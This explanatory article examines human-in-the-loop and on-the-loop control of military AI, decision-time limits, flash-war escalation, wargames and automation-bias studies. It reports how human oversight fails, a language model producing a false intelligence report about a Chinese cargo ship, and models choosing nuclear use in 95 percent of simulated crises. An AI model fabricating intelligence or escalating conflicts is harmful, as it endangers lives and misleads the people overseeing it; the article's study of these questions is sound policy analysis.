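# Human-in-the-Loop and Human-on-the-Loop Control of Military AI, and How Fast Institutions Adapt

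## What do "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean?

A weapon with a human in the loop attacks a target or group of targets only after a person approves it. A weapon with a human on the loop selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. When the human is out of the loop, nobody can intervene once someone has switched the weapon on. Engineers used these terms for autopilots and other control systems long before officers, lawyers and campaigners applied them to drones and missiles.

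The terms now matter politically because officials use them to reassure people. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article by a US Army lawyer, collects examples. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against small drones, told reporters that the military had no authority to leave a human out of the loop. By 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, doubted that a human could stay in the loop for every autonomous decision. How much the difference between these statements matters depends on what the person in the loop does.

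### The steps of an attack

In an attack, a person or machine has to find an object, identify it, decide whether to attack it, strike, and assess the result. Armed forces divide this sequence into steps in different ways. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) reproduces a US Navy description of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. The Navy says the gun searches, detects, evaluates, tracks, engages and assesses the kill by itself.

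A person can act at any of these points. An analyst can watch a video feed to find the object, or compare it with photographs to identify it. A commander can judge whether it is worth attacking. An operator can fire the weapon or stop it from firing, and afterwards someone can assess the damage and call off a second shot. "In the loop" and "on the loop" mostly concern the step from decision to strike. A weapon that searches for and identifies targets by itself can still have a human in the loop if it waits for approval before firing. But even weeks of human planning do not put a human in the loop if the weapon picks the target.

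### From autopilots to weapons

The "loop" is a feedback loop. A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, turns the heating up or down, and measures again. Engineers call this a closed loop. *A Review of the Field of Artificial Intelligence and Its Possible Applications* (Pedelty, 1965), written for NASA, divided control systems into closed loops without a human and systems that include a human. Early designers left the human out only where they thoroughly understood the system and could choose a simple measure of good performance. In other systems, a person still had to supply judgment and adapt to events.

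Pedelty also described how engineers take the human out of the loop. They first get a system working with a human in the loop, then work out what the human does to control it and build machinery that does the same. If the machinery is precise and reliable enough, it can replace the human. Otherwise the human stays with less to do, as pilots did in 1965, when the autopilot held the aircraft steady in roll, pitch and heading while the pilot watched for storms, obstructions and other aircraft. Pedelty wrote that designers had trouble getting an exact description of what the pilot was doing. It is presumably even harder to describe exactly what an officer does when judging whether a truck is worth a missile.

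In Pedelty's account, engineers kept the human as a component because no machine could yet replace it, and ethics played no part. In the later debate about weapons, the human also had to answer for the attack.

Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978) is about the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Engineers in this field were interested in supervisory control, in which a computer makes its own decisions for short periods and under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally steps in. Sheridan and Verplank described automation as a scale of levels rather than a choice between human and no human. The table below follows the wording of a later version from SKYbrary, an aviation safety resource, and adds the nearest loop term for each level.

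| Level | What the computer does | Nearest loop term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the human does the whole task | None needed |
| 2 to 4 | Suggests options, ranks them, or recommends one | Decision support |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the human approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Out of the loop |
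| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | Out of the loop |

At levels 5 and 6, the computer chooses an action, presents it to the human and can carry it out. It needs the human's approval at level 5, but at level 6 it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the action in time. At level 7, it informs the human only after it has acted. The scale rates one task at a time, so a single weapon can search at level 8 and fire at level 5.

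American planners brought "on the loop" into military use. The US Air Force, in a passage that Human Rights Watch quoted in 2012, expected humans to move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", where they would monitor the execution of certain decisions. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who commanded North American air defence, urged the same move in testimony to the US Senate in February 2020, which DiNapoli quotes, because forces had to decide "at the speed of relevance". He was concerned that humans are slow, whereas Pedelty's engineers could remove the human once a machine did the job well enough. These reasons can conflict, because a machine can be faster than a person at a task and still do it worse.

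The definitions most people now cite come from *Losing Humanity*, which Human Rights Watch wrote with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. It defines in-the-loop weapons as those that select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input or interaction. *What does having a person “in the loop” actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence ministry's science laboratory, adds "over", "beside" and "after" the loop. It also defines "in the loop" more strictly, requiring human input at every stage rather than just a command to attack. According to the card, these terms appear in neither British nor American formal doctrine, the official written guidance on how a force fights.

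### When the person does nothing

The difference that matters most appears when the person stays silent. In the loop, silence blocks the attack. On the loop, silence permits it.

Suppose a drone circles over a road behind the front. Its camera picks up a truck, and its software classifies the truck as a rocket launcher.

With a human in the loop, the drone sends the picture to an operator and waits. It strikes only if the operator studies the picture and approves. If the operator is unsure, asleep or busy with another screen, the drone does not strike the truck.

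With a human on the loop, the operator receives the same picture and a notice that the drone is about to attack. An operator who recognises a farm truck carrying pipes can press stop. The veto window is the time from the first chance to see the planned attack to the last moment anyone can stop it. If the operator is unsure, asleep or busy until the window closes, the drone destroys the truck.

With the human out of the loop, the drone classifies the truck and strikes it. The operator may get a video.

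The drone, the camera and the classifier are the same in all three cases, and the only difference might be a software setting. One example is the SGR-1, a sentry robot that South Korea installed for testing along its border with North Korea in 2010. Human Rights Watch reported that the robot could not fire without a human command, but also cited an engineering journal's report of an automatic mode in which the robot makes the decision. The loop terms therefore describe how a force is using a weapon at a given moment, and an outsider inspecting the hardware may not be able to tell which term applies.

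A force that chooses between the two arrangements is choosing which mistake it would rather make when an operator fails to act. If a ship is under missile attack and an operator in the loop freezes, the ship may be lost, which is a strong argument for letting the gun fire unless someone stops it. But in the case of the truck on the road, the drone may kill a farmer because an operator on the loop froze.

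An enemy can also cause the silence by jamming the link. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive on autonomy in weapon systems, lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of weapon failure. Cutting the link to an in-the-loop drone prevents the strike. If the link to an on-the-loop drone is cut, the supervisor loses the veto and the strike goes ahead, unless the designers have programmed the drone to hold fire when it loses contact. Jamming also gives a military a reason to stop requiring the operator's approval, so that its drones can keep working without the link.

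Public descriptions of weapons often leave unclear what happens if the operator does nothing. The C-RAM, a land-based version of the Phalanx, shoots down rockets and mortar shells. Human Rights Watch quotes two accounts of its operator's role. A US Army publication described an operator who certifies each target, while Peter W. Singer, who writes on robotic warfare, described one who "really only exercises veto power". If the operator is distracted, the rocket gets through if the Army's description is right, but the gun fires anyway if Singer's is. Israel's Iron Dome is a clearer case. Human Rights Watch wrote in 2012 that the system recommends a response and an operator must give the command to fire. For the German Mantis gun, Human Rights Watch could not establish from its sources whether the operator who monitored the system could also override it.

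### The American categories

US policy uses different names. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched them to the loop terms, and the match still holds under the 2023 directive.

| Loop term | US category | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | No attack follows |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The attack goes ahead |
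| Out of the loop | Autonomous weapon system | The attack goes ahead, and nobody could have stopped it |

The last row needs a caution because "autonomous weapon" is used in different senses. In American usage, a weapon system is autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can choose targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. The definition covers both out-of-the-loop weapons and supervised, on-the-loop ones. Human Rights Watch preferred the term "fully autonomous weapons", by which it meant out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons whose supervision is too limited to count. It called the Phalanx merely "automatic" because the gun follows a pre-programmed sequence in a structured environment. Two people can therefore disagree about banning autonomous weapons even if they agree about every actual weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions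 Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still finds no agreement on what the term means. The Department of Defense's 2023 change from "human operator" to "operator" was less alarming than it looked because the department defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) pointed out.

In American terms, a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. One approval can cover many deaths if it refers to particular targets, as when an operator tells a drone to attack those five trucks. If the operator tells it to attack any rocket launcher in the valley, the drone selects the targets itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

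The semi-autonomous category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch. The British training card gives the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and launches the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, turns on its own radar, detects the aircraft and calculates how to hit it. There is no attack unless the pilot launches the missile, but according to the card, the missile then completes the interception without the pilot. Whether this counts as having a human in the loop depends on which steps the loop includes, and critics object to the whole vocabulary because of this ambiguity. The Department of Defense bases its answer on the pilot's selection of the target. It then relies on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that the missile's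 seeker will find only what the pilot selected.

The operator of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement before "unacceptable levels of damage occur", so the stop can come after the first shots. None of these categories requires a human in the loop, and Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy contains no such general requirement.

### Software that recommends targets

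A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not itself release a weapon. It falls around levels 2 to 4 of the automation scale, and a person makes the decision in every case. The software changes which targets that person considers.

Suppose software scans a day of drone video showing 400 vehicles and flags six as probable rocket launchers. An officer examines the six, rejects two and approves strikes on four. This does not meet the British training card's definition of "in the loop", which requires human input at every stage, because the software sorted the vehicles alone. It does meet the definition from Human Rights Watch, since no strike could happen without the officer's command. But nobody looked at the other 394 vehicles, and the officer saw the six already labelled as probable launchers. If the software missed a launcher, the officer has no way of noticing.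 If it flagged a water tanker, the officer has to overrule the software, and people tend to accept a machine's answers without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias.

The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows the system to acquire, track and identify potential targets and bring them to the operator's attention, provided that the operator keeps control over the decision to select them. Software that runs in a headquarters, far from any weapon, is harder to classify because the directive's categories are for weapon systems. DiNapoli sees a regulatory gap in the use of AI for target development, the work that precedes the choice of a target to strike.

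### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack under any of these arrangements. Three of its principles come up often in arguments about human control.

- **Distinction** requires an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objects, and never at civilians or civilian property.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.
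- **Precautions** are the feasible steps that an attacker must take to spare civilians, such as verifying the target and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

For the drone over the road, distinction depends on whether the truck is a launcher or a lorry full of pipes. If a bus pulls up behind it, proportionality also matters, and precautions may mean waiting until the bus has gone. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that machines could not follow such rules, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding a person's intentions. That argument was partly a forecast about technology, so better software could weaken it. Proportionality is harder for a machine, because no sensor measures how much destroying one truck is worth to a commander at that moment.

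Brian Burridge, a British air chief marshal whom DiNapoli quotes, held that the human at the end of the delivery chain is legally expected to make the last assessment of proportionality. An operator in the loop can make that assessment before approving the strike, but a supervisor on the loop has to make it while the attack is under way and notice the bus in time to stop the drone.

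## How much time does a human have to decide or to intervene?

When a weapon defends a ship or a base, geometry sets most of the answer. A sensor picks up the threat at some distance, the threat closes at some speed, and at some point it is too near to stop. The time left for a human decision is roughly:

**time available = (detection range − minimum intercept range) ÷ closing speed − system delay**

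The minimum intercept range is the distance from the ship inside which an interceptor either cannot hit the missile or hits it so close that the wreckage still strikes the ship. System delay is the time it takes for the radar to confirm over several looks that an echo is real, for a computer to calculate the missile's course, and for the interceptor to launch and fly to the intercept point.

### A missile coming over the horizon

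The numbers in this example are illustrative. When an anti-ship missile flies 5 metres above the waves, the curve of the Earth blocks a ship's radar from detecting it until it is quite near. Radar waves bend a little around that curve, and a rule of thumb that allows for this gives the horizon distance in kilometres as 4.12 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in metres. A radar 20 metres up can therefore first detect the missile at 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 kilometres.

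If the minimum intercept range is 2 kilometres, the missile has 25.6 kilometres to fly before it is too late to stop it. That takes 88 seconds at 290 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, and 30 seconds at 850 metres per second, about two and a half times the speed of sound.

Suppose an officer needs 10 seconds to look at a track and decide. The officer has enough time for one missile at either speed, but would need 80 seconds to decide on eight missiles arriving together.

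| | Missiles at 290 m/s | Missiles at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time available before delays | 88 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Time needed for eight decisions | 80 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Decisions finished in time | 8, with 8 seconds to spare | 3 |
| Decisions finished if the system delay is 10 seconds | 7 | 2 |

Even without delays, the human makes no decision about five of the eight fast missiles. With a human in the loop, the ship never fires at those five, while with a human on the loop it fires at all eight, including the five that nobody has checked.

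For a supervisor on the loop, whose weapon fires unless they stop it, these figures are the maximum time for a veto, and the actual time is usually shorter. The formula gives the last moment at which a shot still helps the ship, but there is good reason to fire much earlier, because that leaves time for a second shot if the first misses. If the ship launches an interceptor 15 seconds after detection, the supervisor has 15 seconds to veto the launch, plus any time left to destroy the interceptor in flight if it has that feature.

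A navy has more control over detection range than over the speed of the enemy's missiles. If it puts the radar in an aircraft 3,000 metres up, the horizon for the same missile extends to about 235 kilometres. The navy then has more than 13 minutes of warning for the slow missile and about four and a half for the fast one.

The height of the target matters for the same reason. A ship's own radar can detect an airliner flying at 10,000 metres from around 430 kilometres away, if it is powerful enough. When a target approaches at 290 metres per second just above the sea, the crew has the least time but also the least to check, because hardly anything harmless flies that fast and that low. The aircraft that a crew might mistake for an attacker, like the Iranian airliner that the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down in 1988, mostly fly higher, so the crew has minutes to decide.

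### One supervisor and a stream of targets

Time also runs short when no single target is urgent but there are too many to review. Suppose one person spends 45 seconds reviewing each target that software finds. That person can review 80 an hour, so if 100 arrive in an hour, 20 are left over. An in-the-loop system holds those 20 until the person can review them, while an on-the-loop system attacks them without review.

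After an eight-hour shift at this rate, the in-the-loop system has 160 targets waiting, and the last of them will wait another two hours. The on-the-loop system has carried out 160 attacks that nobody reviewed. A commander will notice the queue and probably complain about it. The shortage of reviewers is much easier to overlook in the on-the-loop system, because unreviewed attacks don't form a queue.

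The force could add a second reviewer, which would raise capacity to 160 targets an hour, or slow the software down. It could also tell the reviewer to take 36 seconds per target instead of 45, which would clear the queue with no visible drawback. Journalists have reported even shorter reviews of targets in Gaza. Delays can also occur when the average arrival rate is below capacity, because targets may arrive in bunches. If only 60 arrive in an hour but 20 of them arrive at once, the last of those 20 will wait 15 minutes for a decision at 45 seconds each.

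A headquarters sets the figure of 100 targets an hour when it decides how much software to run and how many people to assign to it. A head of government can face the same kind of queue. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could overwhelm leaders with information in a nuclear crisis while also speeding up the crisis itself, which would leave them less time to assess that information.

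### Phalanx, Aegis, Iron Dome and Bullfrog

The Phalanx gun is the last layer of a ship's defence, with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. A missile travelling at 290 metres per second crosses that distance in about five seconds, and one at 850 metres per second in less than two. Nobody can usefully approve a shot in that time. Instead, the crew decide whether to switch the gun to automatic fire. They can make that decision minutes or hours earlier, when they judge that an attack is likely and no friendly aircraft is near.

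Aegis, the US Navy system that connects a warship's radar to its missiles, lets the crew choose how much to automate. In its manual and semi-automatic modes, people decide whether to fire each time. In the automatic modes, the crew sets criteria beforehand, such as a track's speed, height and heading, and the ship fires at whatever meets them unless someone intervenes. A captain can therefore insist on approving any shot at a high, slow track but let the ship fire automatically at a fast, low one.

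Israel's Iron Dome shows that a human can sometimes approve a shot within a few seconds. Its radar tracks a rocket, its computer predicts where the rocket will land, and the system ignores rockets heading for open ground. At least in 2012, an operator then gave the final command to fire. People in the Israeli towns nearest Gaza have about 15 seconds to reach shelter, so the operator has very little time. But the decision is narrow, and the computer has already provided most of the information needed to make it. Approving a shot by mistake usually wastes an interceptor, though air defences sometimes kill their own side, as American Patriot missiles did in Iraq in 2003. An operator who had to tell a rocket launcher from a farm truck full of pipes would need much longer.

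Drones have brought the same problem to small units on land. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps chose the Bullfrog, a gun turret made by Allen Control Systems. It detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a firearm at them, according to Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026). Janes, the defence publisher, reports that the Marines will mount it on a light vehicle as part of a short-range air defence system, and that its four versions range from a machine gun to a 30 mm cannon. The machine-gun version has an effective range of up to 800 metres, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. The manufacturer puts the cost of shooting down a drone at about $10.

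An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second covers those 800 metres in 16 seconds, enough for one 10-second decision. If eight drones come at once, the crew has no time to decide about the other seven. The crew has more time if a sensor reaches beyond 800 metres and somebody is watching it, because they can then decide whether a drone is hostile before it comes within range of the gun.

In JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, law lecturer Elliot Winter cites Bullfrog as fielded hardware that meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon system. The turret detects, tracks and aims, but it does not meet that definition if a marine must still press the trigger.

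Winter also collects wordings that scholars have proposed for the supervisor's power to intervene. Some ask for "sufficient time for deliberation", and others for the ability to intervene "at any point in time", which Winter places at the stricter end. But the arithmetic suggests that requiring time for deliberation is stricter. A sailor with a hand on the Phalanx's off switch can intervene at any point in the last two seconds of a missile's flight, but has no time to deliberate. A system can therefore meet a rule about access to the switch without giving the supervisor any meaningful use for it. Requiring time for deliberation would force someone to state how many seconds a decision takes.

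### The argument from speed

Officials conclude more broadly from cases like these that people have to step back from individual decisions. The best-known statement of this view is General O'Shaughnessy's Senate testimony (transcript in U.S. Strategic Command, 2020). Senator Gary Peters had asked whether the United States would be at a tactical disadvantage against time-sensitive threats if it required human involvement and its adversaries did not.

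When General O'Shaughnessy called for a move from "in" to "on" the loop, he also said that the approach would identify the key areas in which humans had to make the decisions, ethically and morally. People who quote him tend to stop before that, at "the speed of relevance". He proposed to automate what machines do well and keep people for the rest, but the proposal does not specify who sorts decisions into the two groups. If software sorts them during an attack, a supervisor may never see a decision that the software wrongly classed as routine.

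The argument is strong for a warship facing fast missiles. It depends on there being only seconds to act and on the machine's quick answer being better than a person's late one. Senator Peters's own example, the Russian nuclear-capable underwater drone Poseidon, fits the first condition poorly. At 100 knots, near the top of published estimates, it would need about 27 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres. Finding it would be very hard, but once it was found, there would be time to consult a person.

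Much of what O'Shaughnessy asked for at the same hearing would give people more time. He told Senator Angus King that he lacked adequate sensors to detect something coming over the Arctic. He wanted over-the-horizon radars and other sensors, and said geography would leave little time to respond in Alaska. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reported that he wanted both to automate detection and to move people further out of the decision. These are separate proposals. Faster detection shortens the system delay and leaves the saved time to the human, who loses it if the weapon fires without approval.

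Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly suggests that early-warning software that recognises a nuclear attack sooner could give leaders more time to decide and to calm things down. The software could also report an attack that is not happening, in which case the extra time helps only if leaders use it to check the warning. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) put the warning time for a North Korean launch at under 15 minutes.

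The table puts these cases beside the illustrative ones. The figures for ships leave out system delay.

| Task | Time available | What mainly sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx firing at a missile inside 1.5 km | 2 to 5 seconds | The missile's speed |
| Ship's missiles against a sea-skimming missile, radar on the ship | 30 to 88 seconds | The horizon and the missile's speed |
| The same, with a radar aircraft | About 4.5 to 13 minutes | Whether the navy has the aircraft in place |
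| Leaders responding to a North Korean launch | Under 15 minutes | The missile's flight time |
| One person reviewing 100 targets in an hour | 36 seconds each | Staffing |
| Stopping a suspect cargo ship | Hours or days | The ship's speed and the commander's patience |

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a large language model to produce an intelligence report that spring. The intelligence report wrongly indicated that a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and the military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers about 670 kilometres in a day. Unless the ship was about to reach port, the people supervising the process had time to ask a second analyst where the claim came from.

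A commander who is "hurried by choice" may still have a reason to hurry. A rocket launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and if the strike comes late it may fire again from somewhere else. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026) traces the Pentagon's early AI projects partly to officers' frustration with slow analysis, which had led to American deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. But a commander who waits for a better look at a truck risks losing only a target, and can weigh that loss against the chance of killing a civilian. The argument for speed is weak when the target is a building, unless something or somebody inside is about to leave.

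CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, says Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to control. It accepts that competition with an enemy might make handing control to machines look necessary, but worries that leaders who did so might lose control over escalation and find it much harder to end the war.

### When both sides automate

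A "flash war", in which automated weapons escalate a conflict by reacting to one another, is usually compared to a stock market crash. Keating, drawing on the work of the former Pentagon official Paul Scharre, describes an afternoon in 2010 when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 9 percent within minutes and recovered in less than an hour because trading programs were reacting to one another. In the military equivalent, one side's automated defence would fire at a drone, the other side's would treat this as an attack and fire back, and the two would exchange more fire before any minister had responded. If each reply took five seconds and leaders needed ten minutes to learn what was happening and agree on an order, the two systems could exchange 120 replies in that time. The supervisor on each side might see every one of them as a justified response to an attack.

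Comparing a naval clash to the 2010 crash overstates the danger in one way, because a trade takes a fraction of a second, while missiles need time to fly and ships run out of them. It understates the danger in another way, because no authority can make two hostile navies stop. During the crash, the Chicago exchange's software paused trading in a key contract for five seconds. Everyone who traded that contract had to obey the pause, and prices began to recover.

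Automation on one side can also reduce the time the other side has to decide. Stephen Herzog, a scholar of nuclear weapons whom Keating interviewed, imagines an American attempt to hit a Chinese target with a conventional long-range missile. The launch fails, and a battle-management program reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That is a sensible way to complete the strike, but Herzog says it could cut the time the Chinese have to work out whether the attack is nuclear from minutes to seconds. A ballistic missile takes about five minutes to fly 500 kilometres, so the seconds would be what remained after the warning reached someone who could act on it.

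Nobody has fought a war between forces with AI and autonomous systems, so the evidence comes from wargames. The most cited is in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute. In the game, players fought a conventional conflict with such forces and could choose how autonomously their systems operated. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation, in which moves that players meant to be limited made the conflict worse. Players also chose particular levels of autonomy to show resolve and commitment.

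That second finding complicates the idea that armed forces automate only to save time. A leader who announces that the guns will fire by themselves is making a threat that is hard to take back. Keating recounts a hypothetical from Michael Horowitz in which President Kennedy does this during the Cuban missile crisis, with ships programmed to fire on any Soviet vessel that runs the blockade. The threat is convincing only if the other side believes that nobody will stop the guns from firing. It is weaker if there is a human on the loop, and also because a foreign navy cannot see how the software is set.

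The RAND team also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at reading signals, especially signals of de-escalation. A captain might see that an enemy ship has slowed and turned slightly away, and decide to leave it alone. An automatic mode that fires based on speed, height and heading will respond to the turn only if someone has programmed it to. The team recommended testing new weapons and new ways of operating them before a conflict starts, to see whether they could escalate a crisis. It described its report as exploratory, and a wargame like this can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

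*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger and more controlled test. In it, 214 national security experts, divided into 48 teams, advised a fictional US president during a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, and its commander wanted to turn on an AI system that linked all the ships' defences. Teams could recommend letting the AI fire automatically, letting it choose targets while a human decided whether to fire, or leaving both decisions to people. According to the briefing, full autonomy would make the ships 25 to 30 percent more effective because they could engage faster. Some teams were told that the system had assessed threats correctly 70 to 85 percent of the time in tests, and others were told 95 to 99 percent.

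This difference had no statistically significant effect on what the teams chose, and neither did the crew's level of training. The difference in accuracy should have mattered, because the scenario involves hundreds of incidents over three days. If there were 300, a system that is right 95 percent of the time would misjudge 15, and one that is right 70 percent of the time would misjudge 90. In the second round, the organisers told every team, whatever it had advised, that the president had used the system and that a destroyer had opened fire on the boats and killed Chinese fishermen. The game tests how people choose and respond, but because the organisers scripted the accident, it cannot show that automatic fire makes accidents more likely.

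In autumn 2025 Keating played a later version, run by the Hoover Institution at Stanford, in which the players advised China's president. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests and was supposed to save precious seconds, but every group kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. The system still malfunctioned and killed Americans, but this was again scripted, so it is little evidence of how well human approval works. The players' refusal is more interesting, because they rejected the argument from speed in a scenario built to favour it. However, they were policy staffers in a conference room, and might have chosen differently with ships at risk, like the officer in the scenario who asked to switch the system on.

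In other recent simulations, language models play the leaders. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (Singer, 2026) cites a King's College London study in which models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. Such results concern the models' judgment rather than the speed of weapons, and their meaning is uncertain. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* finds that they offer limited insight into real escalation. League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they argue that nobody yet knows what produces the escalation in these games.

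A separate RAND study for the US Air Force, however, found that individual technologies usually enable failures of deterrence rather than cause them, and that the danger is greatest when several technologies aggravate an older source of conflict. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, objects that most writing on the subject assumes that uncertainty about AI will make crises worse, when it could also make leaders careful. The players in the Hoover game did not trust a system that had never been used in combat, and they gave up its extra speed to keep the final order for themselves.

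## How well do people approve and supervise automated weapons?

Leaving the final order to a person protects civilians only if that person notices when the target is wrong. Soldiers who choose targets with little help from software often don't. CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. In Kunar province in 2011, soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four figures digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a slung weapon. Their commander approved an attack that hit girls who had been cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four.

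More time does not always help. In Uruzgan province in 2010, a Predator drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and moved off until they were 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Analysts who studied the video told the drone crew that they could see children, but the troops who had to decide whether to strike never heard this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties.

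CNA uses such cases to argue that having a person pull the trigger is a poor safeguard. But a list of accidents leaves out the attacks that somebody called off. Even in Uruzgan, the helicopter pilots stopped firing when they noticed people in the bright colours that Afghan women often wear, though this was too late for many of the passengers.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The ship was using its Aegis system with the captain in the loop. The airliner appeared on the ship's radar at 10:47. About four minutes later Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner were killed.

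The crew had mistaken a climbing Airbus for a fighter and told Rogers that it was descending towards the ship. The Aegis displays showed the climb, but no senior officer checked the report against them.

Later analysts trace part of the confusion to a change in the airliner's track number. Aegis first labelled the airliner 4474, then automatically switched to 4131, the number the frigate USS Sides was using for the same aircraft. The number 4474 went to a US Navy attack plane that was landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know about the change. Anyone who looked up 4474 would have found the Navy plane, which was losing height.

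The crew also had reason to expect an attack. Fourteen months earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors after the captain held his fire, and the Navy had since given captains more freedom to shoot first. The crew took the airliner's failure to answer radio warnings as a sign of hostility, though the pilot was probably not listening to those channels. The captain of the Sides, which had no Aegis but received the same radar data, held fire because the aircraft did not behave like a fighter.

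*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats the case as algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's correct advice. According to the paper, Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew overruled it. The Pentagon's investigators found instead that Aegis could not determine an aircraft's type, so people had to make that judgment. Aegis did show the altitude correctly, but the crew misread it or never looked. The crew had four minutes, working equipment and the option of doing nothing, so the requirement for human approval gave them ample opportunity to spare the airliner.

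### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, like an officer who approves a strike on a water tanker because the software labelled it a rocket launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine gave no alert. Errors of commission are the main danger for people who approve targets, since the software shows them labelled candidates to approve or reject. Supervisors are more prone to errors of omission, because they tend to look closely only when something prompts them.

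In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested how well students supervised a computer aid and judged its instructions in a simulated flying task. The aid was reliable but not perfect. Students without it responded correctly to 97 percent of the events that mattered, while students with it responded correctly to 59 percent when it failed to alert them. When the aid gave an instruction that their instruments contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

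*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examined the same question using a military task and a much larger sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

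Horowitz and Kahn found that people who knew least about AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 percent for people with a little more knowledge and experience and 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. But they counted every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Their subjects also averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely do a task have good reason to take advice, so their willingness to change answers is weak evidence of bias.

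Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring bias in May 2025, when they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. This time they looked at rounds in which the AI was wrong and the person could have caught the error by comparing the aircraft with a guide. After adjusting for practice scores and other differences, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for members of the public.

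The gap is large, but the cadets' training may not explain it. The cadets took the test three years after the public, and many more people started using AI in between. They were also much better at the task, answering 77 percent of practice questions correctly, compared with the public's 52 percent. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score out of five is a crude measure of skill. They also counted automation errors only when people changed their answers, which left out cases where the AI agreed with a cadet's mistake, even though such a mistake would still bring down the wrong aircraft in a real attack.

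The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make distrust far more common than bias, but that figure is probably misleading. The cadets received AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been right in roughly 258 of them. The researchers count 229 rejections, which would mean that cadets almost never took good advice. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

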